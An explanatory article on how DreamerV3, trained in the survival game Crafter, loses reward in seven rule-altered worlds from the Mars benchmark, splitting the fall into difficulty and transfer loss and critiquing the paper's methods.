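# Why trained agents fail when some of their world's rules change

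## World models, DreamerV3 and the game of Crafter

A world model learns to predict what an agent will observe, and what reward it will get, after each action. DreamerV3, an agent introduced in 2023 by researchers at DeepMind and the University of Toronto, learns such a model and trains on its predictions. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained DreamerV3 in the survival game Crafter, then ran it in seven versions with partly altered rules. Its average reward fell from 11.5 in ordinary Crafter to between 6.4 and 1.2 in the altered versions, a loss of 44% to 90%.

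### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning to act by trial and error. An agent, here a computer program, interacts with an environment in a series of steps. At step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$ and the agent picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and returns a number, the reward $r_t$. The probability of each new state given the old state and the action, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, defines the environment's dynamics, which in a game are the rules.

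The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning consists in adjusting the policy so that it earns more reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is the return

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 for an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and as 0.84 for one that needs 17. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. Values matter because rewards often come late: a second piece of wood earns nothing in Crafter, but it raises the value of the player's position, since the player can now build a table.

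Often the agent observes only part of the state, $x_t$, so it has to keep an internal state that summarizes what it has seen so far. This internal state changes at every step. The weights of the agent's neural network change more slowly, and only while a learning algorithm is running. An agent with fixed weights can still respond to what happens during a game, but only in ways its weights already allow.

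Reinforcement learning methods are either model-free or model-based. *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation, explains that a model-free agent learns only from interaction, while a model-based agent also builds an internal model of the environment's dynamics and uses it to improve its decisions. The standard model-free method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns without predicting the next screen. A PPO agent plays for a while, compares the result of each action with its estimate, and makes the better-than-expected actions more probable, with a limit on how much the policy can change in one update.

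The line between model-based and model-free agents is less sharp than the names suggest. A policy that plays well must fit the game's dynamics. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that effective decision-making often requires capturing those dynamics implicitly. A PPO agent that has mastered a game therefore also depends on its rules, but it has no separate component that predicts what will happen next.

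### How DreamerV3 learns

The journal article *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of DreamerV3. The agent has three neural networks: the world model, an actor (the policy) and a critic (which estimates values). All three train at the same time on stored experience, while the agent keeps playing and adding to the store.

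The world model consists of six parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{recurrent state:}\quad & h_t = f(a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, h_{t-1}) \\
\text{encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid x_t, h_t) \\
\text{dynamics predictor:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t) \\
\text{reward predictor:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) \\
\text{continue predictor:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t) \\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t)
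\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation (in Crafter, an image) and $a_{t-1}$ is the previous action. The networks compute the function $f$ and the distributions $q$ and $p$, so $p$ now stands for the model's predictions rather than the game's true dynamics. All of them depend on the world model's weights, $\phi$, which the formulas omit for brevity. The latent state $z_t$ is a compressed code for the current observation, and the recurrent state $h_t$ is the agent's running memory. The flag $c_t$ is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. A hat marks a prediction, and $\sim$ means that the network samples the quantity from a probability distribution.

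Suppose the player in Crafter has a wooden pickaxe, faces a block of stone and chooses the action "do". The function $f$ updates the memory with that action. Before the next image arrives, the dynamics predictor produces $\hat z_t$, a forecast of the next latent state, from the memory alone. After enough training, this forecast should represent a gap where the stone was and one more stone in the inventory. When the image arrives, the encoder computes $z_t$ from it. The model learns the rule from the difference between $\hat z_t$ and $z_t$.

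Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses over stored sequences of length $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}\big)\Big]$$

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} &= -\ln p(x_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid z_t, h_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid z_t, h_t) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} &= \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid x_t, h_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big) \\
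\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} &= \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid x_t, h_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{q}$ is the average over latent states drawn from the encoder, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The operator sg ("stop gradient") holds its contents fixed, so $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ pulls the forecast towards the encoder's code, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ pulls the code, more weakly, towards the forecast. Because of the floor of 1, each loss stops affecting training when its divergence is below 1.

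The first term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the reconstruction loss. It penalises the model when the decoder cannot rebuild the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$, which forces these to keep information about everything on the screen, whether or not it is related to reward. Hafner and colleagues blocked either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the representation, and found that performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal.

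The actor and critic learn entirely from the world model's output. Training starts by encoding a moment from the stored experience as a latent state. The actor picks an action, and the model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode continues. This repeats for 15 steps without using the real game. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for sequences from the real environment and "rollout" for sequences that a model simulates. In these terms, DreamerV3 trains its actor on imagined rollouts.

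Fifteen steps is short. Getting from bare hands to a diamond takes far longer, so the critic has to estimate what lies beyond the end of the rollout. Write $s_t$ for the pair $(h_t, z_t)$, now standing in for the true state, and $v_\psi(s_t)$ for the critic's value estimate, with weights $\psi$. The target for learning is the $\lambda$-return, here in the notation of Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*:

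$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big(\lambda R^\lambda_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_\psi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

In this formula $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the model's predictions. At the last step of the rollout, $T$, the return is the critic's estimate, $v_\psi(s_T)$. The constant $\lambda = 0.95$ sets the balance between rewards further along the rollout and the critic's estimate of the next state. With $\gamma = 0.997$, a reward 15 steps away keeps about 96% of its value, and one 333 steps away keeps about 37%. If the model predicts death, $c_t$ is 0 and nothing after that point counts.

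The critic learns to predict the distribution of these returns, and $v_\psi$ is the mean of its prediction. The actor, with weights $\theta$, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\mathrm{sg}\Big(\frac{R^\lambda_t - v_\psi(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\Big) \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\, \mathrm{H}[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)]\Big]$$

When an imagined action leads to a better return than the critic predicted, the fraction is positive and the action becomes more probable. A worse return makes it less probable. $S$ is the spread of recent returns, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and keeps the size of updates steady across games. H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its choices are. It is weighted by a small constant, $\eta = 0.0003$, which rewards some variety so that the agent keeps exploring. This is similar to PPO, except that the experience comes from the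 model. The actor therefore learns which actions lead to high returns in the model's version of the world. If the model has learned that mining stone yields stone, that will happen in every rollout the actor trains on.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap wrote in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, which introduced DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, that earlier world models could not accurately predict object interactions in complex environments. They had games like Minecraft in mind, and Crafter is far simpler. Still, a rule change alters how actions affect objects, and a model may predict those effects unreliably even before the change.

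Tang and colleagues ran *dreamerv3 torch*, an independent reimplementation that now carries a notice that it predates major updates to DreamerV3. Their agent is presumably closer to the 2023 description, in which, for example, the dynamics loss has half the weight given above. Both versions divide the agent into a world model, an actor and a critic.

### What happens at test time

Agents with a world model differ in when they use it to plan. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates decision-time planning, in which the agent consults its model while choosing an action, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself when it is not interacting with the real environment. MuZero and PlaNet, two earlier agents with learned models, plan at decision time. DreamerV3 plans in the background, and when it plays, it samples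 each action from the actor "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it.

DreamerV3 then chooses actions using only the encoder, the recurrent state update and the actor. The reward predictor, the continue predictor, the decoder and the forecast of the next latent state do not affect this choice. When the world's rules change, the old rules still influence DreamerV3's behaviour because its actor was trained entirely in rollouts where those rules held. Its failures therefore do not come from searching through a faulty model.

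A frozen agent's learned weights do not change during the test. In a frozen DreamerV3, only the recurrent state $h_t$ carries information from one step to the next. Zhu points out that when the environment is unknown, the history of past transitions can help identify its dynamics, and $h_t$ summarizes that history. If mining stone has just produced a diamond, the event leaves some trace in $h_t$. But the weights determine how the actor responds to that trace, and they were learned in a world where nothing like it ever happened. Agents also typically reset their internal state at the start of each episode, so a surprise in one test game would not prepare the agent for the next.

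### Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a small two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft and designed to run fast enough for an experiment to finish within a day. The world is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player sees only the cells within four steps to the west or east and three to the north or south. Below this view, the screen shows the inventory and the levels of health, food, water and rest. The agent receives the whole screen as one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, so it has to learn to read its inventory from the image.

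The player has 17 actions: do nothing, move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front ("do"), sleep, place one of four things (stone, table, furnace, sapling) or make one of six tools (a pickaxe and a sword each of wood, stone and iron). An action has no effect unless the player meets its requirements. Food, water and rest run down over time, and when any of them reaches zero, the player starts to lose health. Zombies attack on the grass, more of them at night, and skeletons shoot arrows in the caves. An episode ends when health reaches zero, when the player walks into lava, or after 10,000 steps.

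The aim is to unlock 22 achievements. Seven are for collecting something (wood, stone, coal, iron, a diamond, a sapling, water), four for placing something and six for making a tool. The other five are for defeating a zombie or a skeleton, eating a cow or a ripe plant, and waking up after sleeping. Many achievements depend on others. A task dependency is what a player must hold or build before collecting, placing or crafting an item, and the longest chain of dependencies runs from wood to diamond. The table below shows the requirements Tang and colleagues list for ordinary Crafter. It also shows the share of episodes in which Hafner's human experts and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, completed each step.

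| Step | Requirement | Human experts | DreamerV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | none | 100% | 92.7% |
| Place table | 2 wood | 100% | 85.7% |
| Make wooden pickaxe | table nearby; 1 wood | 100% | 59.6% |
| Collect stone | wooden pickaxe | 100% | 42.7% |
| Collect coal | wooden pickaxe | 86% | 14.7% |
| Make stone pickaxe | table nearby; 1 wood, 1 stone | 78% | 0.2% |
| Collect iron | stone pickaxe | 53% | 0.0% |
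| Place furnace | 4 stone | 32% | 1.8% |
| Make iron pickaxe | table and furnace nearby; 1 wood, 1 coal, 1 iron | 26% | 0.0% |
| Collect diamond | iron pickaxe | 12% | 0.0% |

To collect a diamond, a player needs at least five pieces of wood, five of stone, one of coal and one of iron, in a fairly strict order. The experts, five people who had read the instructions and practised for several hours, collected one in 12 of 100 games.

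Crafter generates a new map for every episode, so an agent has to learn behaviour that works on maps it has never seen and cannot succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. The rules, however, are the same on every map, and so are some patterns in the terrain: coal, iron, diamonds and lava lie next to stone, trees stand on grass, and sand borders the water. Because the agent never sees a rule change, its experience gives it no way to tell which rules could have been different.

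### Reward and score

Unlocking an achievement for the first time in an episode earns a reward of 1, and repeating it earns nothing. Each health point lost subtracts 0.1, and each one regained adds 0.1. Health has a maximum of 9 points, so it can lower an episode's total by at most 0.9, and the total is roughly the number of achievements unlocked. DreamerV3's average of 11.5 in ordinary Crafter corresponds to about 12 of the 22 achievements. Hafner's experts averaged 14.3, DreamerV2 9.0, PPO 4.2, and an agent pressing buttons at random 2.1.

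The reward treats a diamond and a piece of wood alike. To give more credit for rare feats, Hafner also defined a score,

$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln(1 + s_i)\Big) - 1$$

where $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes, from 0 to 100, in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$, and $N = 22$. (This $S$ has nothing to do with the spread of returns in the actor's loss.) The formula is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each percentage so that a single zero does not wipe out the whole.

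Suppose a game has three achievements, and an agent collects wood in 90% of episodes, stone in 40% and a diamond in none. Its score is the cube root of 91 × 41 × 1, minus 1, or 14.5, whereas the ordinary average would be 43.3. Raising its success rate for wood to 95% would increase the score to 14.8, while finding a diamond in 1% of episodes instead would increase it to 18.5. This formula makes scores look low. In Crafter, the human experts reached 50.5%, DreamerV2 10.0%, PPO 4.6% and random play 1.6%.

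The 14.2% that Tang and colleagues report for DreamerV3 in ordinary Crafter is not directly comparable with the 10.0% for DreamerV2, because the scores are computed differently. Hafner computes success rates over all episodes of a training run of one million steps, so the agent's poor early performance lowers the score. Tang and colleagues also train for one million steps, but they score the finished agent in 20 separate trials.

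### Kinds of change and kinds of test

A rule change alters what an action does. For example, mining stone may yield a diamond, a table may require diamonds instead of wood, or lava may be safe to walk on. This changes the transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. A layout change alters where things are found, for example by putting coal in the grass or trees beside sand. It changes the distribution of starting states but not the transition probabilities.

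All of an agent's skills still work after a layout change, though it may look for coal in the wrong place, whereas a rule change may make a skill useless or fatal. Tang and colleagues sort their alterations differently, into terrain, survival settings and task dependencies. Their terrain category includes both layout changes, such as where coal lies, and rule changes, such as whether lava kills. They describe some alterations as changes of appearance, such as making coal look like stone. An agent that sees only the image cannot tell this from a rule that mining stone yields coal, so it counts as a rule change here.

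Zero-shot transfer means testing a trained agent in a new world with no further training there. A world with altered rules is out of distribution, meaning outside the range of situations that training covered. A new Crafter map with the usual rules is still in distribution because it comes from the same generator as the training maps.

An agent may do poorly in zero-shot transfer because it learned the wrong habits for the new world or because the new world is harder. Separating these explanations requires comparing it with a natively trained agent, which is trained from the start in the world where both are tested. The gap between their results is the transfer loss. The fall of 44% to 90% compares an altered world with ordinary Crafter, so it combines the effect of wrong habits with any difference in difficulty and is not a transfer loss in this sense.

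### "Counter-commonsense" for whom?

Tang and colleagues call their altered rules "counter-commonsense". They built Mars chiefly to test language models, and the term fits these models. GPT-4, which most of their language-model agents use, correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's world. Before its first move, it has already learned that mining stone yields stone and that cows are food, so a world in which mining stone yields a diamond contradicts what it has learned.

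DreamerV3 starts from random weights, so it has no common sense for a rule to contradict. If it were trained from scratch in a world where cows attack and diamonds are hidden in stone, it would learn those rules like any others, and ordinary Crafter would be unfamiliar. For such an agent, a rule is counter-commonsense only if it differs from the rules of the world it trained in.

In the world where Tang and colleagues altered survival settings and task dependencies together, a natively trained DreamerV3 scored 15.9%, slightly above its 14.2% in ordinary Crafter. In the world with all three kinds of alteration it scored 4.0%, which they attribute to counter-commonsense modifications that make the game more complex. The added complexity may well be the reason, for example through longer chains of requirements or more ways to die. But the conflict with common sense can't explain the low score,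 because an agent trained only in that world has learned no other rules.

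## The Mars experiment: trained in Crafter, tested in seven altered worlds

Tang and colleagues presented Mars in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. Mars generates altered versions of Crafter to test whether an agent can work out unfamiliar rules while it plays and then act on them. The transfer test of DreamerV3 is in one short appendix. For the main part of the paper, Tang and colleagues trained a separate DreamerV3 in each of the seven altered worlds. They included these natively trained agents only "to provide the reference", but the transfer results would be hard to interpret without them.

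### How Mars alters the game

Most of Crafter's rules fit in one short data file. In Hafner's (2021) public code, the entry for a tree specifies that mining it requires nothing, gives one piece of wood and leaves grass behind. Mars adds many similar entries and creates a new world by changing some of their values, mostly at random.

One set of terrain entries determines what surrounds coal, iron, diamonds, lava, trees, water and the player's starting point. Mars can draw a new neighbour for each of these, or swap two materials, such as stone and iron. Another set determines, for every material except trees, whether the player can walk on it, whether doing so changes the player's health by a point, and whether it kills the player.

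Survival entries describe cows, zombies, skeletons and ripe plants. Each may or may not be edible, move, approach the player or shoot arrows. Eating them, standing next to them or being hit by their arrows can raise or lower the player's levels, as can drinking water or lava.

Task dependencies have the most entries. For each block, Mars can change the item it yields, the tool the player needs, and what remains in its place. The most drastic option shuffles the items, so a block that looks like coal may yield stone. A milder one changes only what trees and grass yield, not minerals. A table may require any of five materials, and a furnace any material that doesn't burn. The ingredients of tools stay the same, on the reasoning that a stone pickaxe should contain stone, but making a tool may require a nearby furnace as well as a table. Tang and colleagues explain that the furnace requirement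 depends on whether the material burns, but their configurations don't always follow that rule. In one test world, stone does not burn, yet a stone pickaxe still requires a furnace.

### Keeping every world playable

Random rules could easily produce a game that nobody can finish. If wood required a wooden pickaxe and a wooden pickaxe required wood, the player could never start. Mars therefore checks each candidate world in several ways.

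To detect deadlocks, it builds an and-or tree of the tasks. An item may have several sources, and the player needs only one of them (the "or"), but each source may have several requirements, and the player must meet them all (the "and"). In symbols, if $M(x)$ is the set of ways to obtain $x$,

$$\text{obtainable}(x) = \bigvee_{m \in M(x)} \; \bigwedge_{y \in \text{req}(m)} \text{obtainable}(y)$$

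where a way with no requirements counts as open from the start. A depth-first search follows each achievement down through its requirements and confirms that at least one path ends in something the player can do with bare hands.

A second program checks whether the player can reach the materials on the map. For example, diamonds might surround every block of stone in a world where the player cannot walk over diamonds and needs stone to mine them. The player can't get to the stone, even though the task tree has no deadlock. Because some altered worlds renew their resources and others use them up, a simulation of the whole sequence of achievements then tests whether the world holds enough of each material, including what mining leaves behind.

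Mars also adds no new objects, keeps the same 22 achievements, gives every tool a use, and balances each resource, so that if cows drain health, something else must restore it. Together these rules ensure that a player can complete every achievement in principle, but not that the worlds are equally difficult. Skilled human players did well in all seven after some practice, which suggests that the worlds are playable.

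### The seven test worlds

Tang and colleagues selected seven of the many worlds that Mars can generate: one for each type of change, one for each pair of types, and one with all three. The table lists some of the changes in each world.

| World | Examples of what differs from Crafter |
|---|---|
| Terrain | Coal lies in grass and iron in sand; trees stand on bare path; water borders stone; the player starts on sand |
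| Survival | Cows are inedible and shoot arrows; zombies do no harm up close and are good to eat; skeletons do not shoot |
| Task. Dep | Every block yields a different item; tables cost diamonds |
| Terr. Surv. | Stepping on coal kills; the player cannot walk on grass; water makes thirst worse and lava quenches it |
| Terr. Task. | Trees yield coal; a table costs four stone and a furnace four coal; mining coal leaves lava |
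| Surv. Task. | Trees yield wood or diamonds; a table costs four coal; drinking requires a sapling; cows attack |
| All three | Walking into water kills; a wooden pickaxe requires a furnace; trees require an iron pickaxe and yield iron |

The Terrain world changes only the layout, meaning what lies next to what. The other three worlds with "Terr." or "All" in their names also change the rules, because they alter which materials are safe or passable. The combined worlds are not sums of the simpler ones. For instance, coal lies in grass in the Terrain world but beside water in Terr. Surv., and the cows in Terr. Surv. do not shoot. Subtracting one world's result from another's therefore can't show how much a given type of change reduces performance.

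Some of these changes make an ordinary habit fatal. In Crafter the player cannot enter water, so an agent can keep walking towards a lake without risk. In the All three world, stepping into the water kills it, as does stepping onto coal in Terr. Surv.

### Where a plan from Crafter breaks

The Task. Dep world shows how a rule change can make a whole plan useless. It keeps Crafter's map, creatures and images and changes only the task dependencies. Six kinds of block yield inventory items, and none yields the same item as in Crafter.

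| Block | In Crafter | In the Task. Dep world |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | sapling, 1 time in 10, by hand | wood, by hand |
| Tree | wood, by hand | stone, with an iron pickaxe |
| Stone | stone, with a wooden pickaxe | diamond, by hand |
| Coal | coal, with a wooden pickaxe | iron, with a wooden pickaxe |
| Iron | iron, with a stone pickaxe | sapling, 1 time in 10, with a stone pickaxe |
| Diamond | diamond, with an iron pickaxe | coal, by hand |

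A table now requires two diamonds instead of two pieces of wood, and a furnace requires four iron instead of four stone. The stone tools need a furnace as well as a table, while the iron tools need only a table.

An agent that entered this world with the habits it learned in Crafter would see nothing unusual at first. It would walk up to a tree and choose "do", which in Crafter would give it a piece of wood. Here the action would have no effect because the agent has no iron pickaxe, so its plan would fail at the first step.

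The agent may still collect wood by accident. Crafter rewards collecting a sapling, which comes only from repeatedly interacting with grass, and DreamerV2 collected one in 87% of its episodes. In the altered world, an agent with the same habit will get a piece of wood from the grass on every attempt. Once it has two pieces, its training favours placing a table, but that also fails because the table requires diamonds.

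Diamonds are easy to get in this world because a player can mine one from any block of stone with bare hands. In Crafter, mining stone without a pickaxe does nothing, so training gave the agent no reason to try it. The agent would have to do it twice and then place a table while holding an inventory that, in its experience, comes at the very end of the game.

Without a table, the agent cannot unlock 14 of the 22 achievements: placing the table, making all six tools, placing the furnace, collecting iron and stone, placing stone, and collecting, planting and eating from a sapling. Collecting and planting a sapling are among the easiest achievements in standard Crafter because they require no tools, but in this world they come after the stone pickaxe, near the end of the longest chain of prerequisites.

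Eight achievements remain possible without a table, but two of them, collecting coal and diamonds, require mining by hand, which is impossible for those materials in Crafter. That leaves collecting wood, drinking, eating a cow, waking up, and defeating a zombie or a skeleton. Even DreamerV2 defeated a skeleton in only 2.6% of episodes. Drinking is also riskier than in Crafter, because each drink has a 10% chance of releasing a zombie.

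The Crafter-trained DreamerV3 averaged a reward of 3.0 here. Allowing for lost health, this is between three and four achievements per game, which is consistent with an agent that never gets a table. But Tang and colleagues do not break the result down by achievement, so we can't confirm from their paper that the agent never got one.

A player who knows the rules would take a very different route. It would gather wood from grass, get diamonds from two stone blocks, place a table and make a wooden pickaxe. It would then get coal from a diamond block and iron from a coal block, and make an iron pickaxe. It could cut down a tree for stone only then, and it would make the furnace and stone pickaxe later still. The natively trained DreamerV3 averaged 8.8 in this world, so it must have learned much of this route.

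### Separating difficulty from transfer loss

Write $R(A, B)$ for the average reward of a DreamerV3 trained in world $A$ and tested in world $B$, with $C$ for ordinary Crafter and $W$ for an altered world. The fall in reward then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R(C,C) - R(C,W)}_{\text{total fall}} = \underbrace{R(C,C) - R(W,W)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{R(W,W) - R(C,W)}_{\text{transfer loss}}$$

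The difficulty term is the reward DreamerV3 loses in the altered world even when it trains there. The table below applies the formula to the rewards Tang and colleagues report. The figures after ± are standard deviations over 20 trials.

| World | Trained in Crafter | Trained in this world | Difficulty | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.5 ± 1.6 | – | – |
| Terrain | 5.3 ± 3.4 | 9.3 ± 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
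| Survival | 6.4 ± 4.4 | 8.6 ± 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Task. Dep | 3.0 ± 2.1 | 8.8 ± 2.8 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Terr. Surv. | 3.8 ± 2.6 | 7.1 ± 2.1 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Terr. Task. | 3.5 ± 0.9 | 6.6 ± 0.7 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Surv. Task. | 2.2 ± 2.0 | 9.6 ± 3.4 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| All three | 1.2 ± 1.3 | 5.1 ± 1.8 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Mean of the seven | 3.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The Crafter-trained agent scored an average of 3.6 in the altered worlds, 7.9 points below its score in Crafter. Transfer loss accounts for about 4.2 of those points, a little over half. The other 3.6 arise because DreamerV3 earns less in the altered worlds even after a million steps of practice in them (the parts don't add up to exactly 7.9 because of rounding). The split is nearly the same for the Crafter score, which gives more weight to rare achievements. That score drops from 14.2% to an average of 4.1%, and transfer loss makes up 56% of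 the drop.

The split varies widely between worlds. In the All three world, which has the largest total fall, most of the loss comes from difficulty. The headline figure of 90% comes from this world, where even an agent trained there earned less than half of what it would in Crafter.

Surv. Task. is the opposite case. The natively trained DreamerV3 agent did better there than in any other altered world, while the Crafter-trained agent had its second-worst result. The world's configuration may explain the difference. A player who knows the rules can unlock several otherwise difficult achievements early, because coal and stone need no tools, sand yields saplings by hand, and trees yield diamonds half the time. An agent with habits from Crafter will collect some wood and try to build a table, but a table now requires four coal. The agent also needs a sapling to drink, and collecting from grass,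 where it has learned to look for saplings, now requires a wooden pickaxe. It is therefore likely to be stuck without tools and short of water.

"Difficulty" here means difficulty for DreamerV3 within a million steps. With longer training, the native agents might have caught up with the 11.5 of ordinary Crafter, and more of the fall would then count as transfer loss. Which worlds are hard also depends on the agent. Tang and colleagues trained ELLM, which earns extra reward for pursuing goals suggested by a language model, in each world. It averaged 4.1 in Terr. Task. and 2.4 in Surv. Task., whereas DreamerV3 did considerably better in Surv. Task. The language model's suggestions draw on common sense, which may well have been a handicap in that world.

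Transfer loss is also ambiguous, because it compares an agent that has never seen the new rules with one that has practised them for a million steps. Some of the gap between them may be unavoidable for any agent encountering the rules for the first time.

### A new layout alone halves the reward

The Terrain world keeps all of Crafter's rules. Trees still yield wood, two pieces still make a table, and every tool works as before. But the Crafter-trained agent's reward fell from 11.5 to 5.3. An agent trained in Terrain reached 9.3, so roughly two-thirds of the fall was transfer loss.

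One likely cause is that the agent looks for resources where they would be in Crafter. In the Terrain world, it starts on sand, trees stand on the bare path found in Crafter's caves and tunnels, and coal is in the grassland. An agent that has learned to head for the mountains to find coal will walk away from it. Another possible cause is that the encoder, which learned to compress images of Crafter, represents a tree on bare path badly because its training images never included one. The rewards alone are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

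Four of the seven worlds have an altered layout, so part of their transfer loss may come from the layout rather than the rules. The other three, Survival, Task. Dep and Surv. Task, keep Crafter's layout and change only rules. In these, the Crafter-trained agent averaged 3.9 and the natively trained agents 9.0. That 5.1-point gap is the transfer loss, and it makes up about two-thirds of the total fall of 7.6 points. Rule changes alone can evidently cause a large transfer loss.

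Tang and colleagues expected terrain changes to be the easiest, survival changes moderately hard and task dependency changes the hardest. Among the single-change worlds, Task. Dep did have by far the largest transfer loss. Results were somewhat worse in Terrain than in Survival, but rewards in both worlds varied so much from trial to trial that the difference could easily be chance.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

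If the twenty trials are independent games, they are enough to establish a transfer loss in six of the seven worlds. A rough 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 4.2 to 7.4 points in Task. Dep and from 5.6 to 9.2 in Surv. Task, and the intervals for four other worlds also exclude zero. In Survival the interval runs from −0.5 to 4.9, so the experiment does not clearly show a loss there.

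These intervals reflect only how much the games varied. Two agents trained in the same world with different random seeds can also end up with different skills, which is why Hafner trained ten agents per method. Tang and colleagues do not state how many they trained per world, and "20 independent trials" may mean 20 games played by a single agent. If there was only one Crafter-trained agent, its peculiarities affect all seven transfer results. If separately trained agents differ by about two points, roughly the spread that Crafter's public scoreboard gives for DreamerV3's reward, luck in training could explain much of the losses of around 3 points in Terr. Surv. and Terr. Task. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a loss of 7.4.

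Each type of change was also tested in only one world. Mars could produce a task-dependency world in which only one late item changes, or one where nothing works as before, and the selected Task. Dep world is close to the second extreme. Tang and colleagues deliberately chose seven worlds of varying difficulty, so the average transfer loss of 4.2 is not an estimate for altered worlds in general.

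The software is less of a concern. The agent ran on *dreamerv3 torch*, the outdated reimplementation, but it performed like the original in ordinary Crafter. It averaged a reward of 11.5 in Mars's version of the unaltered game, close to the 11.7 listed for DreamerV3 on the scoreboard that Hafner publishes with Crafter's code. Mars's version also differs slightly from the original game because it lets the player drink lava. With results this close, neither difference is likely to explain a fall of several points in the altered worlds. Still, the later DreamerV3 might behave differently in those worlds.

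DreamerV3 is also no longer the strongest agent for this kind of game. In *Craftax-classic*, a faster version of Crafter, the agent from *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* earned 69.66% of the maximum reward after a million steps, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human players. Mars has no results for this newer agent. An agent that plays the ordinary game better might see its performance drop less in an altered world, or the drop might be larger because the agent depends more heavily on long chains of rules.

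It is not entirely clear from the paper whether the Crafter-trained agent could learn during the test. Tang and colleagues write that they tested "the model trained in Crafter" and describe no further training, so its weights were presumably frozen. They nevertheless conclude that DreamerV3 "struggles to quickly adapt". If the weights were frozen, the result shows how well old behaviour carries over to a new world rather than how quickly DreamerV3 can relearn.

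### The missing floor

Tang and colleagues also ran no random agent in the altered worlds, which limits every claim about how much skill the trained agent kept. In ordinary Crafter, Hafner's random agent earned 2.1, which provides a baseline for DreamerV3's 11.5. Without a similar baseline for the altered worlds, we don't know how rewards of 3.0 in Task. Dep and 1.2 in All three compare with random play.

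A random agent's reward in Crafter is a poor substitute, because it depends on which achievements are easy there. The agent woke up after sleeping in 94% of episodes, collected a sapling in 50%, planted it in 45% and collected wood in 24%. Almost all of its reward came from these four achievements. In the Task. Dep world it would almost never get a sapling, which requires a stone pickaxe, but it would collect wood nearly every time it interacted with grass. It might also pick up a diamond. These changes could cancel out or change its reward considerably. In the All three world, where walking into water kills, many of its games would probably be short.

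In Task. Dep, the Crafter-trained agent earned 34% of the natively trained agent's reward (3.0 of 8.8), but this may overstate how much skill it kept, because random play may also earn some reward. If random play earned 2.1 there, as in Crafter, the Crafter-trained agent would have kept only 0.9 of the 6.7 points that separate skilled play from random play, or 13%. With the same baseline in Surv. Task. and All three, where it earned 2.2 and 1.2, it might have kept nothing, or its old habits might even have made it worse than random, but the data do not settle this.

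Tang and colleagues trained PPO separately in each Mars world, and its average reward ranged from −0.7 to 2.1. A negative total means an agent lost more through injuries than it gained from achievements. But PPO reached only 1.9 even in ordinary Crafter, less than half the 4.2 that Hafner measured and far below the 10.3 that the public scoreboard lists for PPO with a larger network. The low rewards therefore reflect a weak baseline at least as much as the altered worlds.

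### Which conclusions survive

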